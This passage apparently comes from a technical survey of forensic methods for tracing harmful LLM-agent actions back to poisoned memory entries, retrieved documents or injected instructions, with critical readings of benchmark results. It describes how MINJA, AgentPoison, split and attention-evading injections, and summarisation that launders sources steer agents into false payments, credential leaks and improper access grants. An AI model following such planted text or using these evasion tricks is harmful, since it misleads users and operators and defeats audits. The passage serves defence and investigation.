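| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.13–0.18 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Shapley value, few orders | 0.68–0.79 | 0.55–0.63 | 418–1,043 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.72–0.82 | 108–152 |
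| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.84 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.79–0.89 | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.78–0.85 | 19–44 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |

Recall on the long documents could not reach 1 because some of the inserted instructions ran across two passages. This gave each document about six planted passages, and the methods could select only five.

AttnTrace was about 15 to 19 times as fast as TracLLM because it needs only 30 readings of a shortened context. It was more accurate mainly on the poisoned documents, where it scored 0.95 against TracLLM's 0.80 on the HotpotQA dataset, for example. The two tools were nearly equal in accuracy on the injected instructions.

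The very low figures for leave-one-out show what five duplicates do to a but-for test in practice.

The simplest method did almost as well as TracLLM here and took only a few seconds, so these tests alone hardly justify TracLLM's longer search. TracLLM's advantage was larger when there were fewer planted passages or when the passages depended more on each other. With only one planted passage, its recall was 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for the single-passage score. When the researchers planted two passages that worked only together, TracLLM found 95% of them in the instruction attack and 91% in the document attack, while the single-passage score found 14% and 36%. AttnTrace later found 98% and 99% in the same kind of test.

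A forged account number might differ from the real one by only a digit or two. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested TracLLM on ten wrong answers that each differed from the correct one by a single word, such as "ATS-5" in place of "ATS-6". TracLLM flagged only planted passages and found 69% of them.

### Planted records in a medical agent's memory

Both teams also tested their tools on AgentPoison, the trigger attack on stored records described earlier. They used EHRAgent, which answers questions about patients' health records and consults examples of past tasks. They put three malicious records into its memory, each with a trigger phrase, and placed 50 retrieved records in the model's context. The attribution tool had to select five of those 50 as responsible for the attacker's sequence of actions.

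With AgentPoison's own trigger, AttnTrace found all three planted records, and removing the five records it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 3%. With four other ways of choosing the trigger, recall was between 0.94 and 1, and removing the five flagged records lowered the success rate from 76–89% to 2–7%. TracLLM did about equally well, with recall of at least 0.98 in every test.

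Precision was 0.56 to 0.60. The highest possible figure was 0.60, because the tool had to return five records and only three were planted. Every result therefore included at least two genuine records. The fall in attack success shows that the five records together contained what the attack needed, but not which of them mattered, so an operator who deleted all five would lose some genuine records.

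This experiment comes close to the investigator's task, but under favourable conditions. The planted records were in the attacker's own words and shared an unusual phrase with the request. The agent had not written or summarised any of them. In the invoice example, the context contained three entries, so a tool that returns five would return them all. The investigator would then have to rely on the ranking, but neither paper reports how often a planted record ranked first in this test.

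### Tracing wrong answers to poisoned documents

Two other tools work on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents that software retrieves for it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. The software retrieves the five documents closest to the question. A language model reads each one separately and judges whether it is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. The software sets aside the flagged documents and retrieves more until it has five that the model considers harmless. It can therefore find poisoned documents that were not in the original context but would have been retrieved once the first ones were removed.

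In tests with three attacks on three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers then tried to mislead the judge by adding to the poisoned documents either the correct answer or a sentence claiming that the text leads to it. Neither trick raised the share of missed documents above 4.7%. They concede that the method cannot trace attacks meant to produce random wrong answers, because such answers give too little information about which document to suspect.

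The judge assesses a document's content, which may not show how the document affected the answer. This approach works when a poisoned text openly states the false answer, but it failed completely on the policy-styled documents that Ahad and colleagues planted.

Largely the same team then built RAGOrigin. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents it partly as a remedy for this reliance on obvious wording. RAGOrigin first determines how far down the search results to look. It divides the documents into small batches, in order of their similarity to the question, and has the model answer the question from each batch alone. It stops once enough batches have produced an answer other than the one being traced.

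RAGOrigin then scores each remaining document by averaging three measurements: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well its content matches the question, and how much it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It clusters the scores into high and low groups, so the investigator doesn't have to guess how many documents the attacker planted. RAGOrigin doesn't need access to the model's internals.

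Wang, Geng and colleagues compared all three tools on poisoned documents. RAGOrigin did best, with precision and recall of 0.97 to 0.99 in about four seconds. RAGForensics reached 0.90 to 0.99 but took nearly three minutes. AttnTrace did best when the researchers split one malicious instruction into four pieces and scattered them. It found 77 to 87% of the pieces, while RAGOrigin found 28 to 37% and RAGForensics at most 13%, because those two assess each document separately. But current models mostly resisted this attack, and the researchers had to delete the user's own instruction from the prompt for the test.

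Another drawback of using RAGOrigin on an agent's memory is that two of its three measurements give higher scores to entries that resemble the request. If an agent loads all its stored memory into every session, a planted entry can cause harm without resembling the request.

### What a high score establishes

An attention weight measures how much of a token's information enters a mixture. It does not show what that information was or whether later layers used it, so a high weight cannot prove that a passage caused the output. The researchers' observation about full stops illustrates the problem, since nobody thinks the full stop itself caused the output.

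Two experiments support using attention to find the responsible passage. In the first, removing the five passages that AttnTrace named cut the attack success rate from 77% to 1%. The second simulated an attacker who knows about AttnTrace and spends up to 10,000 steps optimising a malicious text to receive little attention while still producing the wrong answer. The attack worked in at least 94% of cases, but AttnTrace ranked the malicious text first every time. By the measure used in that test, the optimisation could not reduce the text's attention below 0.3 without spoiling the attack, whereas ordinary passages stayed below 0.1. Attention therefore reliably identifies this sort of text, at least in the one small model tested, but showing that a text caused the output still requires removing it and checking whether the output changes.

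TracLLM's scores are closer to a causal test because they depend on actual changes to the context. But removing passages also shortens the context, and Wang, Geng and colleagues point out that length alone can change the probability of an output.

An investigator may blame a suspicious passage that had no effect. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an airline-booking example in which a decoy looks worse than the plain memory that caused the harm. This is mainly a danger for methods that judge content, such as RAGForensics, because methods that measure influence should give an ineffective decoy a low score. However, the tests of TracLLM and AttnTrace counted the planted passages as the responsible ones, so they don't show how well either tool rules out decoys.

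Asking the model which passages it used is not a safe way to find the responsible one, because models cannot reliably tell where content in their context came from, as Dash and colleagues note. An attacker can also write a poisoned document that tells the model not to cite it. GPT-4o correctly cited 88% of the poisoned documents on one dataset, but only 50% after Wang, Zou and colleagues added such a line to each one.

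A responsible passage need not be malicious, either, as with the approval preference in the invoice example. TracLLM cites a case in which Google's AI search recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza because the context included a joke from Reddit.

It therefore makes sense to run attribution first, then examine the few passages it finds. DataSentinel, a detector for injected instructions, flagged every clean document in one long-context test. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed at most 21% of the attacks.

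The model may also have produced the output without relying on any passage. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest calculating the probability of the output with no context. A high probability would mean that the model's own knowledge or habits explain at least part of the output.

### Closed models and long sessions

Companies that sell access to a model usually don't release its attention weights, so AttnTrace runs the recorded context and output through an open model and uses that model's attention weights instead. With Llama-3.1-8B as the substitute, recall was 0.87 to 0.92 for injected instructions that had misled six closed models, including GPT-5 and two Claude Haiku models, compared with 0.93 for Llama's own outputs. In another trial, GPT-4o-mini wrote a glowing review of a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. Llama's attention weights were highest on the 100-word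 passage containing the instruction, and the search through 18,350 words took 36 seconds.

The substitute works well here because the planted text largely determines the output, and any competent model would connect the two. But it finds the passage most strongly linked to the output in Llama, which may not be the one the closed model followed. For example, if the context contained both a stored rule and its source document, the closed model might have followed one while the substitute attended to the other. TracLLM can avoid a substitute by running the closed model on parts of the context and measuring how closely each new answer matches the recorded one. It found 90% of the planted passages this way with GPT-4o-mini. This method works only while the company still offers the same version of the model.

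Another problem is that agents act in steps, and each step has a different context. In the sessions Yang and colleagues describe, the software adds the retrieved memory to the request before the first step. The memory then stays in the context throughout the session, so an investigator can score it against each action separately. If the agent instead searches its memory with a tool, an entry may not enter the context until partway through the session.

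Suppose a planted note tells the assistant which file contains a supplier's bank details. The assistant opens the file and pays the account listed there. Attribution for the payment would probably point to the file. To find the note, the investigator has to treat the decision to open the file as a second output and score the context that preceded it. Similarly, if the assistant wrote out its reasoning before paying, the payment may depend most on that reasoning, and the investigator has to find out what led to it.

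An investigator could work backwards like this, but errors could build up along the way. The AgentPoison tests did not cover this, since they treated the sequence of actions as one output. Time is a smaller concern. At 20 seconds per output, AttnTrace would score a whole 50-step session in about 17 minutes, while TracLLM, at 400 seconds per output, would take more than five hours. The operator would also need the exact context of every step, which OpenClaw, for example, does not store.

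### Activations when a memory is read back

An investigator could learn more from activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token, than from attention weights. The investigator could replace the activations for a stored entry with those from a harmless version and see whether the action changes, which would be a causal test inside the model. They could also train a simple classifier on activations to recognise whether a model is treating a remembered sentence as an order or as information. That would be useful for a forged policy, whose wording reveals little. Both approaches require the weights of the model that acted, because a substitute's activations would show only how the substitute processes the entry.

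*AttnTrace* reports one small observation of this kind on retrieved text. For a single question with ten poisoned documents, Wang, Geng and colleagues plotted the key vectors, which attention heads use to compute their weights. The vectors for the last tokens of the poisoned documents formed a separate cluster. But one method had generated all ten documents to support the same answer, so some similarity was expected, and a single planted entry would not form a cluster. None of the four papers on these tools tests activations on a memory that an agent saved itself and retrieved in a later session.

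### From the passage to its origin

All four tools return a passage or a list of passages. In a document collection, this may nearly identify the source, because each passage belongs to a file. *Who Taught the Lie?*, by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, presents RAGOrigin, which identifies a set of texts but not the person who supplied them.

When the responsible passage comes from an agent's memory, investigators also need to find out how it got there. In the invoice example, a perfect attribution tool would identify the note about the new account, or the overview if the software had merged the note into one. The context does not show when the assistant saved either one, or that the account number came from a supplier's document.

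## Testing an entry's effect by removing it and replaying the task

Once investigators have a short list of suspect entries, they can remove one, run the task again and see whether the agent still takes the harmful action. Researchers call this counterfactual replay. It gives more direct evidence than attention weights do, but it requires a working copy of the agent. Because agents act partly at random, a single replay can easily mislead.

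### MemAudit's two scores

Tan and colleagues built MemAudit for operators who have already seen harm and want to know which memory entries to delete. It takes a set of harmful events and gives each entry two scores.

The first is a but-for score. For each entry retrieved in a harmful event, MemAudit removes the entry, repeats the search and runs the request again:

influence(m) = h(q\*, y\*) − h(q\*, f(q\*, R(q\*, M without m))).

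As before, h is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. If the software retrieved the same entry in several harmful events, the entry's total score is the sum of its scores from those events.

The formula removes the entry from the store, so another entry can take its place in the context. MemAudit used this method for a shopping agent, but for a question-answering agent, whose logs listed the retrieved entries, it removed the entry from the logged context. The two agents' influence scores therefore measure slightly different things.

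The second score measures how much an entry contradicts similar entries across the whole store. MemAudit links entries with similar meanings, and a small language model judges whether each linked pair conflicts. To score an entry, MemAudit multiplies the strength of its conflict with each linked entry by their similarity, then adds up the results. The assumption is that genuine entries on one subject mostly agree, so a planted one should stand out.

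MemAudit rescales both scores and combines them:

suspicion(m) = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × contradiction.

It scores every entry against the unchanged store before deleting the highest-ranked ones together, because an early deletion could change the scores of entries examined later.

The three entries in the invoice example show when this works. The example assumes that the payment would have failed without the approval preference, that the forged note fully contradicts the record of the old payment, and that no other two entries conflict. The table gives each entry's suspicion score, first with the original three entries and then with a second copy of the forged note in the store. Each component of the score is scaled so that its highest value is 1.

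| Entry | One forged note | Two identical forged notes |
|---|---|---|
| Forged note | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 each |
| Approval preference | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Record of the old payment | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |

MemAudit ranks a forged note first when there is only one, but when there are two, it ranks them last. Neither shows any influence in the but-for test, because when one is removed, the other still causes the same action. Both also contradict the genuine payment record, so that record looks inconsistent with the rest. An operator who deleted the two highest-ranked entries would lose both genuine ones and keep both forgeries.

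### Attack success after deletion

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user gets the agent to save false reasoning. In question answering, the planted entries made the agent shift the letter of its multiple-choice answer whenever the question contained the word "food". In web shopping, they led an agent looking for a toothbrush to buy a product from the brand DenTek. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the store in the question-answering test and 15% in the shopping test. The table gives the attack success rates for GPT-4o. Every deletion method removed the same number of entries.

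| Entries deleted | Question answering | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Chosen at random | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| Retrieved most often | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Most contradictory to nearest neighbours | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| Highest influence score | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Highest contradiction score | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| Highest combined score | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o-mini also fell to 0% on both tasks, and a DeepSeek model fell to 0% in web shopping. For DeepSeek in question answering, three of the paper's tables give 10% after deletion, but a fourth gives 0% for what appears to be the same test with 20% poisoned entries. Tan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

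Replay alone left a third to a half of the attacks working, so the combined result depends heavily on the contradiction score and on how the two are weighted. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 on replay instead of 0.6, attack success stayed between 19% and 40% for every model and task. Tan and colleagues seem to have compared the weights on the same tasks they used for the final results. An operator dealing with a different attack would not know the best weight in advance. The results are averages of ten runs, reported without error bars, and the code is not public.

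A more serious problem for forensic attribution is that these figures measure attack success after deletion, not whether the deleted entries were the poisoned ones. The researchers planted the poison themselves, so they could have counted how many of the deleted entries were poisoned, but they report neither that count nor the total number of deletions. An audit that removed all the poison along with many genuine entries could also have achieved 0% attack success.

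Tan and colleagues argue that lower attack success also indicates that the agent remains useful, because they treat any wrong answer to an attacked question as a success for the attacker. This is reasonable for those questions, but they report no results for questions that the attack didn't target. In web shopping, the attack counts as successful only if the agent buys the DenTek product. An agent that lost its useful memories and bought nothing would therefore look fully repaired.

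The method also fails abruptly when more of the memory store is poisoned. In question answering, when the poisoned share rose from 20% to 25%, attack success after deletion jumped from 0% to 60% for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for DeepSeek. With half the store poisoned, attack success was 90 to 100%. In web shopping, it was 0% with 15% of the store poisoned and 80 to 87% with 24% poisoned.

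The researchers' explanation matches the example of the two notes, since poisoned entries can substitute for one another and no longer look anomalous once they agree with each other. The sudden jump may also have a simpler cause. If MemAudit deletes a fixed number of entries, even slightly more poisoned entries than that would leave some behind.

An investigator should not take 20% as a safe limit. The risk depends on how many poisoned entries could be retrieved for the same request. The question-answering agent retrieved the five entries closest to each question, so five forged notes about one supplier could fill the whole retrieved set, even though they would be only 0.05% of a store with 10,000 entries. When a store is heavily poisoned, Tan and colleagues recommend cleaning all of it or restoring an earlier copy, if the operator kept one.

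### Replaying from a saved state

*DriftGuard* describes a live defence that learns from replays, and its replay method would also suit an investigation. The airline-booking case with the decoy shows why replays are necessary. The agent retrieves five memory entries before it looks for a flight and pays. The decoy has unusual wording, closely matches the request and receives a lot of attention, while a routine-looking entry contains a payment address that the attacker controls. The agent sends the user's credentials to that address and reports a successful booking. Of the five entries, the routine-looking one is the only one that prevents the leak when changed.

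The replays work as follows:

1. The software restores the agent, its tools and their surroundings to a saved state just before an action.
2. It lets the agent continue to the end of the task with its memory entries unchanged.
3. It restores the same state, and a language model rewrites one entry to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the harmless content. The agent then continues to the end again.
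4. It compares the two runs and records whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.
5. It does this three times for each entry and keeps an effect only if at least two of the three comparisons show it.

Rewriting an entry, unlike deleting it, keeps the context about the same length and prevents another entry from moving up to fill the gap. However, the model that rewrites the entry has to identify the harmful part first. If it treated the payment address in the airline case as routine and left it in, the replay would wrongly indicate that the entry didn't cause the harmful action. The researchers discard replays in which the rewrite failed to remove the suspected mechanism, but a person or program has to detect the failure. An investigator could guard against missed failures by also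 replaying the task with the entry deleted.

The first of the four effects is weak evidence of harm, because a useful entry can also change what the agent does next. The other three count only improvements, so if rewriting an entry turns a harmless run into a successful attack, that does not count against the original entry.

Each retrieved entry needs its own replays. With four entries and three repetitions, the software runs 12 altered continuations and three unaltered ones for a single action. To avoid running replays in live use, DriftGuard trains a seven-billion-parameter model on the replay results. Before the agent acts, the model estimates the probability of each of the four effects from the request, the session so far and the retrieved entries. An entry's risk score is the highest of these four probabilities.

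This added 1.5 seconds to a task on average, while direct replay was about 20 times slower. Replay would therefore take roughly half a minute, which is too long for someone waiting for a booking but hardly matters to an investigator examining a single payment.

#### What the predicted scores are worth as evidence

The researchers measured the trained model's accuracy mainly by average precision. They ranked all entries from most to least suspicious. For each entry that actually had an effect, they calculated what share of the entries from the top of the list through that one had an effect, then averaged these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of all entries that had an effect.

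With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, DriftGuard scored 0.499 on MINJA, compared with 0.369 for the best prompted model, Claude Opus 5 with examples in its prompt, and 0.064 expected from random ranking. On the broader attacks in MPBench, the corresponding scores were 0.242, 0.130 and 0.041. Another table lists 0.502 on MINJA and 0.221 on MPBench for the full DriftGuard model with the same agent, so small differences between these figures mean little.

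This is useful for deciding which entry to examine first but would be poor evidence that an entry caused the harm. If the model is set to wrongly flag 10% of the entries that had no effect, it catches 66.8% of the MINJA entries that had an effect and 55.2% of those in MPBench. About 64 in 1,000 MINJA entries had an effect. The model would flag 43 of these and 94 others, so only 31% of its flags would be correct. On MPBench, the share would be 19%.

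The live defence can tolerate many false flags because it only rewrites the flagged entries. On one benchmark, the researchers set the threshold at a risk score of 0.033, and the defence cut the success rate of sleeper memories from 77.4% to 3.3%. An operator could reasonably rewrite an entry with an estimated risk of 4%, but that estimate is too low to identify the entry as the cause of an incident.

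The answers used for scoring in these tests also come from a majority vote over replays, so a high score shows that the model predicts replay results well, but not that those results were right.

### How chance can implicate an innocent entry

Suppose an agent takes the harmful action in 60% of runs, whether or not a certain entry is in its context. If an investigator removes the entry and replays the task once, there is a 40% chance that the agent does no harm and the investigator wrongly concludes that the entry was the cause. If the investigator tests three such entries once each, the chance of reaching that wrong conclusion at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

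More replays help only if the investigator uses a strict rule.

| Rule for blaming an entry | Chance of blaming an innocent one |
|---|---|
| One replay without it is harmless | 40% |
| At least two of three replays are harmless | 35% |
| The harm disappears in at least two of three paired comparisons | 15% |
| Five replays in a row are harmless | 1% |

Counterfactual Composition Testing uses the second rule when it removes an entry, and here that rule is barely better than a single replay. DriftGuard's pairs do better because a pair counts only if the unaltered run is harmful and the altered one is harmless. For independent runs, this happens by chance in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs. But for DriftGuard's first effect, a changed action, a difference in either direction counts. If harmful and harmless runs always differed in the next action, chance alone would produce this effect in 47% of majority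 votes. DriftGuard gives both runs in a pair the same random seed, which should lower these figures if the seed actually gives both runs the same random variation.

Testing more entries also raises the chance of blaming an innocent one. With thirty innocent entries and five replays of each, the chance that all five replays are harmless for at least one entry is about 27%. Requiring eight harmless replays in a row reduces this to 2%.

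A rule that requires every replay without the entry to be harmless can miss an entry that only makes harm more likely. If removing an entry lowers the rate of harm from 60% to 20%, five replays in a row will be harmless only 33% of the time. It is better to run the task many times with and without the entry and compare the rates of harm. With 20 runs each, the investigator would expect about 12 harmful runs with the entry and four without it. If the entry had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about 2% of such comparisons.

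The original incident should not count as one of the runs. Investigators are looking at it because it went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent goes wrong. MemAudit subtracts the harm in each replay from the harm in the original event, which is always 1. In the 60% example, an entry that had no effect would therefore have an average influence of 0.4 per event. If the software had retrieved it in ten harmful events, its expected total would be 4, more than an entry that did cause harm could get from three events. Subtracting from the rate of harm in fresh, unaltered runs would avoid this.

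DriftGuard's average precision on the AgentPoison attack rose from 0.582 to 0.614 when the researchers increased the number of paired replays per entry from one to three. Four or five replays brought no further gain. Three may still not be enough to judge one entry, because the researchers were training a model on many entries, where some of the errors average out, while an investigator may have to reach a conclusion about a single payment.

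### Replaying steps instead of entries

Other tools test the steps in a session. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model make the decision at that step again many times, and lets each run continue to the end. It then reports how often the harm occurred, with a confidence interval. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The agent had already made the decision before the refund call, so blaming the call would be a mistake.

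Repeating an early step also repeats the later ones, so a change in the outcome may come from a later step. Suppose a harmful run had three steps, and the second determines the outcome and goes wrong half the time. Redrawing the second step lowers the rate of harm from 100% to 50%. Redrawing the first lowers it by the same amount, because the second is then redrawn too. Redrawing the third changes nothing. Shah therefore attributes the harm to the latest step that still has a clear effect when redrawn, and calls it the point of commitment.

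The method found the right step in an artificial model with a known answer. In another artificial model, where harm required two steps to go wrong, it gave those steps Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45. A third step's value was close to zero, and the total was 0.909, against an exact value of 0.91. These tests show that the calculations work, but not how well the tool would do on a real agent.

This kind of replay could easily miss a planted memory. If the office assistant always pays the forged account while the note is in its context, redrawing its decisions won't prevent the payment, and no step will appear responsible. That would at least suggest the cause lies in what the assistant read. Shah's software can also edit the history at a given step, which an investigator would need to do to remove the note.

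*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces steps instead of sampling them again. A language model proposes up to three corrections for a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across tasks in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing.

The rule can count a lucky success as a repair. If a failed task would succeed on 40% of reruns anyway, at least one of three corrections that had no effect would still appear to work 78% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues did not rerun the tasks without corrections for comparison, so it is hard to know how many repairs were luck. When they repeated the procedure three times on 12 failed mathematics problems, the repair rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. A successful correction also shows only that changing the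 step could have saved the task. The original mistake may have come earlier, because a later step can sometimes make up for it.

For the two browsing tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected session would have succeeded, and nobody ran the session to confirm it. A manual check of 30 repairs on each benchmark found that 90.9% of the accepted repairs in web search and 86.2% in medical browsing were correct. That is fairly accurate, but an investigator should still describe such a result as a prediction.

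The model proposing the corrections was also given the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. In web search, where the main result was a repair rate of only 21.9%, withholding that answer lowered the rate by 21 percentage points. In the invoice example, the investigator would know the right account number, but after a bad recommendation or a missed check, there may be no right answer to give the model.

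### Making the replay match the original

A replay is good evidence only if the restored agent behaves as the original did. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this with 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. The test used a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

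The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones, and the software started each replay with the original run's random seed. The replays still diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20%. The snapshots did not record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers, so each replay drew from the wrong position in the sequence. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, the replays matched the original run in all 24 states.

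Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the problem, because all five copies from the same snapshot had the same fault and so agreed in every state. Comparing final results with the original would also have missed it, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the results matched in every state. To catch this kind of error, an investigator has to compare an unaltered replay with the original log, call by call. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring the database files had no effect until they also reset copies held in working memory, and the software gave no error message.

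Hosted models make exact replay even harder. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model run by an outside company, none of the four replies matched, while all 34 matched on a system they controlled. The hosted test was tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed. But Shah points out that hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove random choice, because the number of requests a server processes together slightly changes its calculations. An investigator therefore usually has to run the task many times on a hosted model and compare how often the harmful action occurs with and without the entry.

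The proof in *DriftGuard* assumes faithful replay from a common state with the same seed, an assumption that may not have held for its hosted agents. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, neither Causal Agent Replay nor CausalFlow has a measured rate of agreement between replays and the original run. They propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should report this rate. That seems a reasonable requirement for incident reports too.

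At a minimum, the investigator needs to preserve or reconstruct four things:

- The model version, along with its standing instructions and sampling settings. A newer model might refuse an instruction that the old one followed. The harm would then disappear whichever entry the investigator removed, and every entry would look guilty.
- The tool responses. A replay must not send a second payment, so the tools have to return recorded answers. This works only until the agent makes a call it did not make the first time. In the hosted test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 repeated calls had already left the recorded path. Someone then has to simulate the missing responses, and Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.
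- The memory store as it stood before the harmful session. A later copy might also contain a record of the wrong payment, with the same account number, which would make the note look innocent.
- The retrieved entries and their order. The DriftGuard researchers found it necessary to repeat their replays partly because changes in retrieval or order could alter what the agent did, even from the same saved state. If the operator never logged the retrieved entries, Tan and colleagues warn, an audit may rank the wrong ones.

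A replay can miss part of an entry's effect even when the investigator restores everything correctly. Suppose that in session 6 the assistant used the forged note to update the supplier's details in the accounting software. If the investigator restores the state before session 9 and removes the note, the assistant still finds the new account in the software and pays it. This replay shows that the note was no longer necessary by session 9. To measure the note's whole effect, the investigator has to start before session 6, or both remove the note and restore the supplier's original details.

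An investigator can also keep an entry's wording and change only its stated source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite another group's experiment that presented the same false claim either as the model's own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it did not appear to be their own thought. In the invoice example, the investigator could replay session 9 with the note labelled as a claim from a supplier's document. If the assistant then stopped to check the account number, the missing label would help explain the payment.

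## Tracing an entry back to its source through summaries and copies

An investigator can relabel the note as a supplier's claim only after learning that it came from a supplier. Replaying the task can show that the note caused the payment, but the note is a single sentence in the assistant's own words. To trace it to the supplier's document, the investigator needs a record that the software made when it saved the note, because nobody can reliably reconstruct one later.

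### What a write record has to contain

Besides the text itself, a useful write record has six fields, two of which are hashes. A hash is a short number that software computes from a text. Changing one character changes the hash, and constructing a second text with the same hash is not practical. An investigator can therefore use a recorded hash to check whether a document is the one the agent read, even if the memory store kept no copy.

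The table shows the six fields for the invoice example. It uses the variant in which the memory software merged the note and a phone number from an outsider's e-mail into one overview of the supplier.

| Field | Contents in the example | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The assistant, working for the clerk | Whether the assistant, a colleague or a script added the text |
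| Time and session | Session 1 for the note, session 5 for the overview | Which transcript to open |
| Source hash | The hash of the supplier's document | Which version of the document the assistant read |
| Context hash | The hash of everything the model had read when it wrote the note | A check that the transcript is complete and unaltered |
| Parent entries | None for the note; the note and the phone number for the overview | The connection from session 5 back to session 1 |
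| Transformation | "Summarised from a document" or "merged from two entries" | Whether the document or the software's rewording produced the claim |

A hash helps only if somebody kept the original. If the company has deleted the supplier's document, the source hash can confirm that a copy from the sender's mailbox is the same file, but it can't be used to recover the file. The context hash is even harder to use, because with OpenClaw an investigator would have no stored context to compare with it, and a reconstruction that differed by one space would not match.

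*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a record with the first five fields, plus a trust level, a weight for each parent and a digital signature. The record has no field for the transformation, so an investigator would have to compare each entry with its parents to see what the software changed. It also has only one source hash, but the overview has two sources, a document and an e-mail, so the investigator would have to trace it back to them through the parent entries.

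### Labels that end with the session

A simpler approach is to label text as trusted or untrusted. FIDES, a defence from 2025, labels text by its source as an agent works and blocks actions that would depend on untrusted text. When Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES on their forged company policies, it blocked 99 of 101 attacks in the session where the agent first read the document. But FIDES was built to protect one session at a time, so it keeps its labels only while the session is running. After the agent had saved the document and retrieved it in the next session, the label was gone in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

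Ahad and colleagues then stored the label with the entry. Their software marks each uploaded document as external in the store. When an agent later retrieves a marked document, the software searches it for sentences that tell the agent which data fields to include, and deletes them. This blocked the attack in 107 of 110 cases.

The result measures the label and the deletion together, so it does not show the label's effect alone. In a separate check, the label survived in all 55 cases. The paper also says the method fails on health records with two of the models. This is hard to reconcile with only three failures in 110, unless the two statements describe different tests.

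An "external" label would help an investigator a little by ruling out the company's own staff as the source of the text, but it would not identify the outsider who wrote it. Ahad and colleagues also concede that the label is lost in summaries. If an agent summarises an external document and saves the summary, the software labels the summary as internal, so a planted instruction in it is no longer marked as external when the agent retrieves it.

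### Summaries that hide their source

Signing each entry does not solve this problem. To sign an entry, the writer's software combines the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. When the office assistant summarises the forged document, it signs the note with its own key, and the signature is valid. The signature proves that the assistant wrote the note and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show whether the account number is right or whether it came from the user, the document or the model.

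Summaries can drop the warning that a claim is unverified, even without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested summaries of text that claims somebody has authorised an action but also states that nobody has verified the claim. Five ordinary summarisers lost the "unverified" part in 10 to 13% of cases. Models compressing text for memory lost it much more often, from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The claim of authorisation survived. All the memory compressors were small models, so larger ones may do better.

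*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports a similar change in software that extracts facts from conversations. The software turned casual, hedged remarks into confident statements with dates. In one test, Alice, who was only allowed to view files, was falsely described as an administrator, and agents gave her access she should not have had. The agents responded to how confident the wording was, and adding a tag about the source made no difference.

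The tag would still help an investigator, but it could lead them to blame the wrong person. Suppose a colleague had said, "I think Alice might be an admin now." The false entry came from that colleague, but the software removed the doubt. To judge the colleague fairly, the investigator needs the original words as well as the name.

Summarising can hide a memory's source even when the attack rarely succeeds. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. In its test with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, summarising hid the source in 99.0% of cases, although the attack succeeded in only 8.3%. Filtering entries by source after the summary did not work, because the information was already missing. The paper's proposed defence keeps a record of each source's authority outside the memory text and checks it before the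 agent acts. The loss of source information during summarising is a good reason to store provenance in separate fields, where the next summary can't drop it.

An agent can also lose track of a source by passing information through a tool. Once the assistant has copied the new account number into the accounting software, the number seems to come from the company's own records. Ouyang and Hou class tool outputs as semi-trusted because a signature can prove which tool returned the text but not who supplied its contents.

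Copies can also look like independent confirmation. The note and a saved record of the payment would agree on the account number, but both depend on one forged document. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make a planted instruction look like established practice. An investigator with a complete list of parents could trace both entries to the forged document. But if the number had passed through the accounting software, the list would probably stop there.

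### Signed entries and an append-only log

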